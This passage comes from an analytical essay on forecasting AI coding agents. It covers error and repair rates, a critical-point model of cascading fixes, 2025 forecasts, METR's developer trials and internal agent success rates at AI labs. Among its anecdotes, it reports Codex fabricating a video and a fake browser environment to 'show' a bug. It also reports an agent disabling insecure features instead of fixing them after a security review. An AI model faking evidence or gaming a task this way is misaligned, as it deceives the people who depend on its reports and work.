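Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors. Across all their desktop recordings, Claude 3.7 made 1.9 errors per attempt and left 1.05 unrepaired, while Sonnet 4.5 made 1.0 and left 0.35 unrepaired. Unrepaired errors therefore fell by two-thirds between two models released seven months apart, and making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to this decline than better repair did. The decline amounts to halving about every four and a half months, which is close to the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon. With only two models and slightly different sets of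 tasks, the match could be a coincidence.

Repairing only some errors doesn't seem to help much. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. This fits the assumption that one unrepaired error usually makes a task fail. But the repairs may not have caused the success, because easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix.

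A model can make fewer errors without getting better at repairing them, so a forecaster can't assume that r will rise just because e is falling. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B repaired only 18.7% of its faulty steps on two tool-use benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the model's errors but left its recovery rate largely unchanged. A method that specifically trained recovery raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

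People can also repair an agent's mistakes, but their work doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the number of mistakes. METR notes that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways that each take more labour to fix.

### When repairs cause new errors

So far, a repair either works or doesn't. But an agent that fixes one bug may introduce another, and the fix for that one may break something else. Suppose each repair creates m new errors on average, and each of those needs a repair of its own. One original mistake then leads to

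1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

repairs, provided m is below 1. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. This is a true critical point, like the one that determines whether an infection dies out or spreads. It serves here only as an illustration, not as a tested model of agents.

To see how sharp the change is, take a task on which the agent makes ten original mistakes. Assume that the number of new errors per repair varies randomly around m (a Poisson distribution), that the agent notices every error, and that it can keep working indefinitely:

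| New errors per repair (m) | Average repairs per original mistake | Chance that the agent ever clears all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | no limit | 2% |
| 1.1 | no limit | 14% |
| 1.05 | no limit | 37% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100% |

Success rises from 10% to 90% as m falls from about 1.12 to 1.005. If m halved every four months, this would take less than three weeks, compared with 18 months for compounding alone. Real agents have limited time and money, so they might become useful only when m falls to about 0.8, where each mistake needs five repairs. Even then, the fall from 1.12 would take only two months.

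So a steady improvement could, in principle, produce the kind of sudden change that users describe. It is unclear whether agents were ever near this critical point. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied made only one or two errors per attempt on average, whereas runaway repairs would produce long chains of errors. But those tasks were fairly short, and the researchers counted several failed attempts at the same repair as one error. A large programming project, where a change in one file can break many others, might have a much higher m.

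### Sudden collapse in simulated tasks

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) looked directly for abrupt failure. They built three simulated environments in which a program tracks the true state of the world at every step. In the first, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In the second, it finds its way through doors that need keys and switches. In the third, it runs software tools that depend on each other's outputs.

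The researchers varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions its actions had to meet. In the main experiment, they ran each of 16 combinations 100 times. They counted a drop as a cliff only if they could show statistically that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings.

In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with a state size of 20 (two doublings) or more. Compounding errors can't easily produce a drop that sharp. If errors rose in proportion to state size, each doubling could lower success by at most 25 percentage points, and success would take more than four doublings to fall from 90% to 10%.

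In 71–78% of the failed runs near the cliff, the agent's record of the world became unreliable before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of these runs. In the object-moving task, the accuracy of Haiku's record fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at the time of that action.

This is good evidence that agents can fail abruptly as a task grows. It is much weaker evidence that they improve abruptly over time, because the sudden drop in performance comes with increasing task size. A fixed task would suddenly become possible only if better models pushed the point of failure beyond that task's size. A finer search found a critical state size of 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

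Song and Cai say that stronger models reach the cliff later, but this ranking gives that claim little support. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller, cheaper relative of GPT-4o, and both are more than a year older than Haiku 4.5. The critical size has no clear relation to a model's age or general ability, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The figures also come from one agent design with a particular kind of memory, and Song and Cai did not test their result on realistic benchmarks.

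### What anyone was measuring before late 2025

METR has published time horizons since March 2025, and these reflect both how often models make mistakes and how often they repair them. Nobody seems to have tracked either rate separately across models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 by a later model, and noted that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. This single comparison did not produce a recovery rate that could be plotted over time.

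Sinha and colleagues published their execution lengths in September 2025, but they compared models at a single point in time. The recovery and collapse studies all date from 2026. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, at first found only ten papers on the theory of failure, reliability and oversight among more than 1,400. It leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

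So nobody could have used a trend in r, m or the critical state size to predict when the change of late 2025 would come, because a forecast needs at least two measurements of the same quantity. Duan and colleagues showed that such measurements are possible by counting errors and repairs in recordings of existing models. Someone could have done the same for each new model as it came out.

The time horizon is the only related quantity that METR tracked, and it shows no sign of a critical point. If m had fallen below 1 on many kinds of task at once, the horizon should have jumped. But it rose by only a little over half a doubling between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Under simple compounding, a rise of that size increases success on any given task by at most 14 percentage points. METR's intervals are wide, so the true rise could be larger, and an average over many tasks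 could hide a jump on one kind of work.

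## Coding agents in 2025: who foresaw the change, and when

The main evidence of a jump in late 2025 comes from programmers who changed how they worked. To judge whether anyone foresaw this, it helps to go through the year in order and look at what people had written before each event.

### February to April: two forecasts with dates

Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and runs code from a programmer's command line, as a research preview in February 2025. OpenAI's Codex cloud and Google's Jules followed in May, according to Willison's review of the year. Programmers can give either agent a job and come back later to a finished change.

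In a well-known forecast on 10 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

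In the same interview, Amodei used exponential trends to support a larger claim, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. For the 90% forecast, he pointed to "what we are finding", presumably at Anthropic. If that forecast had come true on time, inside knowledge would have deserved at least as much credit as any trend.

The forecast had a threshold and a date, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or what counted as code. Ryan Greenblatt graded it in October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). He generously assumed that Amodei meant only Anthropic's own code. His best estimate was that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting throwaway scripts would bring the company's average closer to 90%.

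By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He qualified this only when asked again, saying he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt read the original forecast as about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. He thought his own expectations would have scored slightly more than one bit better, meaning he had considered the actual outcome a little over twice as likely as Amodei had.

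Greenblatt now expected it to take nine to fifteen months to reach 90%, which means between December 2025 and June 2026. In late January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic passed 90% between seven and eleven months after the forecast. But Cherny's figure isn't an official measurement, and Greenblatt had concluded that another employee's claim of 90% in 2025 was false. A second Fortune article from the same week reported that AI was still writing only 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

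The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described coding agents that would sometimes save users hours or even days, but would be unreliable in practice, and the best ones would be expensive. It predicted that models would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. They made less than a fifth of that gain by then and still hadn't reached 85% at the end of the year. The public survey that Epoch AI reviewed was also too optimistic about this benchmark.

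*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the forecast more favorably, counting the target as a near miss because Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% in September. Under more standard conditions, the same models scored 74.5% and 77.2%. The scenario didn't specify which conditions it meant, so a reader could call the forecast nearly right or badly wrong.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own work by dividing the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario. Across all the numerical predictions, the result was about 65%. At that pace, something the scenario placed at the end of 2025 would have arrived around May 2026. The individual results varied a lot:

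- Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario. The graph contained an error, and against a corrected central path the figure was 104%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

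The scenario was also faster from the start than its authors' median expectation, so the 65% overstates their error. They judged most of their descriptions of agents to be about right, and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. Still, they wrote that their timelines had got longer over 2025, although programmers were announcing a leap by the end of the year.

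### July: experienced developers take longer with AI

In the year's most rigorous test, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who worked on open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

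The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

| Effect of allowing AI on the time a job took | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
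| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A job that takes two hours without AI would have taken 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developer would have believed it took about 1 hour 36 minutes. The measured effect was 19% more time, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs where developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

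The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they slowed down more on tasks they knew better. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to beginners or small new projects, where none of this would apply in the same way.

They also wrote that more reliable models, faster responses or better ways of using the tools could reverse the result by speeding up the same developers. In early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a fix but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. They thought a significant speed-up might come "soon" if progress continued, but didn't name a date.

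The trial is also a reason for caution about everything programmers reported later, because the experts in it were wrong about whether AI was making them faster or slower at their own work.

### August to October: steady progress, and a decade of agents

After GPT-5 came out in August, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028, and guessed that progress would "feel relatively steady for the next year or two".

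Greenblatt's trend line was fairly accurate in the short run. Starting from METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, it predicts about 3.6 hours for the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. METR first measured that model at 4 hours 49 minutes, which is about two and a half months ahead of the line and well within the measurement error. But his forecast of what the models would be like to use was poor. For many programmers, the next few months didn't feel steady at all.

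Karpathy was more dismissive. In an October interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said people should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them, and that current agents "just don't work", The Decoder reported. He was talking about agents as general workers, and complained that they had no functioning memory, weren't multimodal enough and couldn't reliably handle complex jobs on a computer. His later change of mind was about programming, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

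Others had already started relying on agents. In his October newsletter, Willison wrote that he had finally moved from giving them small jobs to large pieces of work on his main codebases. Claude Code had written most of a redesigned permissions system for Datasette, his data-publishing tool, in over 100 commits (saved sets of changes) under his supervision.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a convincing video of the software working before one change and failing after it. Luu checked by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. Despite this, Luu was using agents heavily by late 2025.

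Sales also grew quickly before November, even though agents basically didn't work then, by Karpathy's account. The AI Futures Project quotes a statement from 2 September that Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, which means it doubled about every four weeks.

### November and what people wrote afterwards

At the start of November, most people considered Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, the best coding model. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, lists four models that overtook it or each other that month: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, on 24 November, Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but both Willison in January and Fowler in May remembered it as a November model. People seem to remember several weeks of releases as a single moment.

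Willison had access to Opus 4.5 the weekend before its release. In two days it did most of the work on 20 commits, which added about 2,000 lines of code across 39 files. His access ran out before the job was finished, so he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. On release day, he wrote that he couldn't say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*).

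Six weeks later, he described the same model as part of an inflection point at which models crossed an "invisible capability line". In May he said that it had taken a little while to become clear that the agents had become good. Hindsight may have made the change seem sharper to him. But his weekend was also a poor test, because Sonnet 4.5 was already good enough for the work he gave it, so a better model could not do much better.

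In November, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and gave 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, which he called the biggest change to his work in about two decades of programming. He still advised people to watch the models "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. For him, the main benefit was being able to take on more projects rather than working faster. In a February statement quoted by Willison, he said that agents basically hadn't worked before December. That is harsher than his own figures, since he had already trusted agents with a fifth of his code in November.

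Willison collected similar accounts. The writer and former software executive Paul Ford wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models from just months before. The public coding activity of Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, was light through the autumn and rose sharply in December, January and February. LeadDev quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, as calling the November and December releases "the tipping point".

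### A break, or the next point on the curve?

The measured size of the step varied between benchmarks at the time. It was small on SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9% and Opus 4.5 80.9%.

The change looks more dramatic on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1% seven weeks later, which nearly doubles the odds of success. But the two models come from different companies, and OpenAI's earlier models may already have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on this kind of work. METR's time horizon rose by about one doubling between August and November on its original tasks, and by a little over half a doubling on its revised ones. METR's faster trend line implied a rise between those two amounts.

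The broadest measurements show the earlier trend continuing, but they could have missed a real break because of what they leave out. In the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR examined, the human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Willison's weekend with Opus 4.5 involved more than a hundred times as much code. An agent could get much better at keeping a project of that size coherent without fixing many more of the bugs that need only short fixes.

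Benchmarks that run automatic tests also don't measure how well the code is written. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and many were simply badly written.

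The study also shows that a model can become more useful while its benchmark score hardly changes. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of fixes that passed the automatic tests went from 60 to 63 out of 95. According to METR, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. If the November models continued in that direction, users would have noticed improvements that didn't show up in SWE-bench scores. This is a guess, because the study's newest model is Sonnet 4.5.

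Across all five models, the evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. When METR counts only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4 points and could easily be chance. METR doesn't treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because it gave each agent a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

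### METR tries to repeat its trial

METR had started a second randomised trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The agents had improved by then, but the experiment had become much harder to run. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks and called them an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI:

| Group | Change in time from allowing AI | 95% interval |
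|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero effect. The larger problem is that the trial was missing some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

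These effects probably hide some of the benefit. Suppose the new developers held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time that work took. A 4% saving on the rest would then mean about 13% overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found savings of up to 20–25% under assumptions chosen to give high estimates, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. Savings were also hard to measure for developers who ran several agents at once, because nobody could say how long each job had taken.

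METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The results don't separate work done before the November releases from work done after them, so they can't show whether the speedup changed in November.

The refusals are some evidence that the tools helped, since people gave up paid work to avoid going without them. But the first trial's developers had also believed that AI was helping them when it wasn't. Even the highest estimates from the second trial are far below what we would expect if an agent that "basically works" had replaced one that basically didn't, at least for experienced people working on code they know well.

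### Why a small improvement could change so much

A simple calculation may reconcile modest productivity gains with Karpathy's complete change of habits. Suppose that instructing an agent and checking its work takes a share c of the time the job would take by hand. With probability p the result is usable. Otherwise the programmer does the job by hand after all. The expected time, as a share of doing it by hand, is

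time = c + (1 − p)

so the agent saves time whenever p is greater than c. If c is one half, an agent that succeeds 45% of the time makes the work 5% slower, and one that succeeds 55% of the time makes it 5% faster. A programmer who knew these numbers would never use the first agent and would always use the second. Their habits would change completely while their output changed by about a tenth.

With the same c, METR's 19% slowdown corresponds to a p of 31%, and its 18% time saving to a p of 68%. Under the compounding formula, p rises from 31% to 68% after 1.6 halvings of the error rate. If the rate halves every four months, that takes about six and a half months, which is roughly the time between the two trials. The match proves little, because METR's intervals are wide and the value of c is made up, but it suggests that ordinary progress was enough to turn a slowdown into a speed-up.

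The rival explanations for late 2025 involve different parts of this calculation. Better models raise p. Willison credits a year of reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the code, after which agents went "from often-work to mostly-work". The timing of the first switches supports his explanation. By late January, Cherny had gone two months without writing code by hand, so he stopped around the release of Opus 4.5, and Karpathy had switched by December.

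Better tools lower c, and some also raise p. Tools alone can't easily explain the date of the change, because Claude Code had been available since February and Codex cloud since May. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the models, since companies train each to work with the other. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to continue a job beyond the amount of text it can handle at once, by condensing its earlier work. Claude Code already did something similar.

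Price is a less obvious possible explanation. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the previous Opus price. A programmer who switched to it after using the cheaper Sonnet for everyday work would have noticed a larger improvement than one who had always paid for the best model.

The holidays gave programmers time to learn to use coding agents. Willison recalls that many spent the break experimenting and that some, himself included, got carried away. He began several very ambitious projects, including a slow, buggy version of JavaScript that nobody needed, and later dropped quite a few. This holiday experimenting probably explains much of the burst of reports in January and some of their excitement. It doesn't explain why some people switched before the break, or why Lütke's activity stayed high through February.

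Word of mouth then brought in people who hadn't been following the tools closely. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had tried AI tools occasionally for two years and thought they were garbage. He tried again around the start of 2026 because he kept hearing that programming was changing, and called the result astonishing. If the time horizon doubles every four months, someone who checks every six months sees it nearly triple between checks. By February 2026, METR estimated Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, at about 4%.

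The most plausible account combines these explanations. The November models were a fairly ordinary step, but they arrived when agents were already close to being worth using for many programmers, and the holidays then led people to discover this within the same few weeks. The models may also have improved more sharply on long jobs, but no published measurement from the time could have detected that.

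### Different projects crossed with different models

If the threshold depends on c, it should vary with the work, and it did. Willison gave agents large parts of his own codebases in October 2025, before any of the November models came out. Others crossed the threshold much later. In October 2026, Willison described a developer called Jacob whose team was running extreme experiments in game development, with agents working under very little supervision. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, was the first model that could work this way for them. Claude Opus 5.5 came close but couldn't. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review, it switched off the insecure features instead of repairing them.

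Even within one project, agents can be good enough for some jobs and not for others. In June 2026, Luu was comfortable shipping large amounts of code that no human had reviewed, but still found that models wrote poor tests without close direction. Luu relies on random testing to catch the mistakes, which few software teams do. This lowers c a great deal because a machine does most of the checking.

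On 24 November 2026, Willison published a post titled *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. That is one every four months, about as often as the time horizon has recently doubled. So an inflection point may be little more than how people experience a doubling that happens to affect their work.

### Who had named a threshold or a date

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
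| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About half at Anthropic in October, nearly all by January on Cherny's account, and 20–40% at most other businesses |
| AI 2027, April | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, and 80.9% at the end of the year |
| Becker and colleagues, July | Developers become faster with AI than without | "Soon", if progress continued | Probably happened by early 2026 |
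| Greenblatt, August | Two-week time horizon | Around the start of 2028 | Ahead of his line by November |
| Karpathy, October | Agents that work as general assistants | About a decade | He gave agents most of his coding within three months |

The people who expected fast progress were right about the direction, but mostly expected it too early. If Anthropic passed 90% around the end of 2025, that was nine or ten months after Amodei's forecast, about twice the midpoint of his range. An error of five months is small compared with the uncertainty from not knowing a threshold, so his forecast would have been useful to someone planning a year ahead at a company like his, though it would have misled most other employers.

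Amodei's company could also influence the result, since it sells a coding agent and has a strong incentive to have its staff use it. And the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much AI helps. Greenblatt thought that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive as before, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

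AI 2027's SWE-bench forecast failed in a different way. Its threshold was precise and anyone could check it, but when agents became useful depended little on reaching it. Programmers changed their habits while the score was still four points below the threshold.

None of these forecasters said how high any measured capability would have to be before programmers handed over most of their work, and none predicted that this would happen in November or December. METR's faster trend line came close to Opus 4.5's actual time horizon, but nobody had written beforehand that the change would come at a time horizon of five hours.

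Becker and colleagues came closest to having what a forecast needs. Their threshold, the point where AI stops slowing developers down and starts saving them time, had an obvious meaning, and they had measured how far one group of developers was from it. But they lacked a rate of change, which requires a second measurement. By the time METR tried to make one, many developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

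## Work inside AI companies in 2026: two tests that point different ways

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was publishing figures on how often agents succeeded at jobs its own researchers gave them, and Google had released a similar figure. These figures can be used to test whether a benchmark trend predicts when agents will succeed at real work. Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Forecasters had predicted the size of the speed-up beforehand, so the investigation also tests their predictions.

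### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A task is something they ask a coding agent to do, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by an estimate of how long each would take a human.

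METR picks its tasks beforehand, pays people to do many of them and scores the results with a program. OpenAI's tasks are real work, but the human times are estimates and another AI model judges the outcomes. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because work that is hard to grade tends to be hard to do.

Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

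Use of the agents grew much more abruptly than their success rates. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so running time had at least tripled in two and a half months. The median researcher, who had used agents only modestly at the start of the year, was using more than $600 worth of computation a day. OpenAI doesn't identify a success rate that triggered this growth.

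On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its best-known figure: agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

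The odds of success are 11 times higher for the checks than for the inference code. On the curve METR fitted for GPT-5, that difference equals about four doublings of the horizon, or 17 months at four months per doubling. The difference may be partly because the inference tasks are longer. Still, an agent could become dependable at one part of a researcher's job more than a year before another.

### Naam's comparison

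Naam compared the companies' figures with what a forecaster would expect from benchmarks. He used 80% horizons and got the benchmark figures by converting ECI scores into METR-style ones. His ratios imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He takes Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Source of the expected 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's |
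|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| ECI estimate for the frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

Naam concludes that the influential charts are badly misleading about AI's current abilities and their growth. He blames the need for tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, which steers benchmarks away from messy work. An addendum to his essay discusses three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

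A conversion error alone is unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap. Under the formula Ho and colleagues fitted, the ECI score would have to be wrong by 0.95 of their original units, which is nearly the whole distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The conversion is much less reliable for the 26.7-hour estimate. An 80% horizon that long would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, and METR called anything above 16 hours unreliable in its May notice. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore less reliable than those of 33 and 41.

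Anthropic's position mainly affects the same two large ratios. If its models were well ahead, the frontier estimate would describe those models, not the ones OpenAI's and Google's researchers were using. The smaller ratios compare like with like, so a lead for Anthropic can't remove them. Such a lead could mean that agents do better on real work at Anthropic, but Naam points out that the company hasn't published comparable data.

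Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or for a result that the data can't support. Like faulty tasks in METR's suite, such requests cap the success rate. If 20% of requests were impossible, every agent's 80% horizon would be zero.

OpenAI's two figures, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Between them, success falls more slowly with task length than it does on METR's curve for GPT-5. Both figures fit METR's slope if 12% of the tasks are impossible and the agents follow that slope on the rest. The 80% horizon on the possible tasks would then be about 35 minutes rather than 12, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 11-fold. Other explanations would fit the two figures equally well, so 12% is only an illustration.

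Much of the remaining gap could arise because METR and OpenAI base their task lengths on different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and maintainers can be 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the codebase, a job that METR would label ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. So Naam's ratios may not show that the benchmarks mismeasured the agents. But a forecast that used METR's hours to predict when an employee's three-hour job would become safe to delegate would still have been far too early.

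### Is the gap growing?

If the gap grows, real work would follow a separate, slower trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's curve would predict.

Four months is only about one doubling on METR's faster trend, and the tasks changed while OpenAI was measuring. OpenAI reports that researchers delegated longer and more high-level work over time. Sorting tasks by how long they take humans corrects for length, but not for people handing over vaguer or more ambitious jobs as they come to trust the agents. In the example above, if the share of impossible requests rose from 12% to 15%, it would cancel nine-tenths of a doubling, or almost all of the agents' gains over the four months.

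METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could do something similar by keeping a sample of old requests and running each new model on them. Without that, a forecaster can't tell from OpenAI's data whether the agents are improving slowly or users are demanding more of them.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update tested messy work by adding tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than humans did.

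The claim that no design was useful is second-hand and may not be exact. Even if it is, zero successes would be weak evidence about when the first will come. If METR had judged 20 designs, for example, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%. "Useful" is also an all-or-nothing standard, like exact match in arithmetic, so designs could improve steadily for a long time before any passed.

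The philosophy task may suit forecasting better, since the models' scores can approach human scores gradually. Either task will need repeated measurements before it has a trend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thought much more research was needed.

Poor results on judgement are compatible with the rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues report, because AI research also includes a lot of programming and other work that a computer can check.

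### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Two weeks earlier, METR had published its assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

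METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier pace was already fast, since the baseline starts around when Ho and colleagues place the 2024 acceleration.

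The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

These differences affect when a threshold would be reached. The table assumes that horizons had been doubling every four months, that the threshold is five doublings away, and that the AECI's speed-up carries over fully to the horizon.

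| New pace relative to the old | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 18 months |
| 1.4 times | 14 months |
| 1.9 times | 11 months |
| 2.9 times | 7 months |

Uncertainty about the speed-up alone therefore gives an 11-month range of possible dates, nearly as wide as the range that a tenfold uncertainty about the threshold gives at the old pace.

METR's estimate also depends on models that outsiders couldn't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

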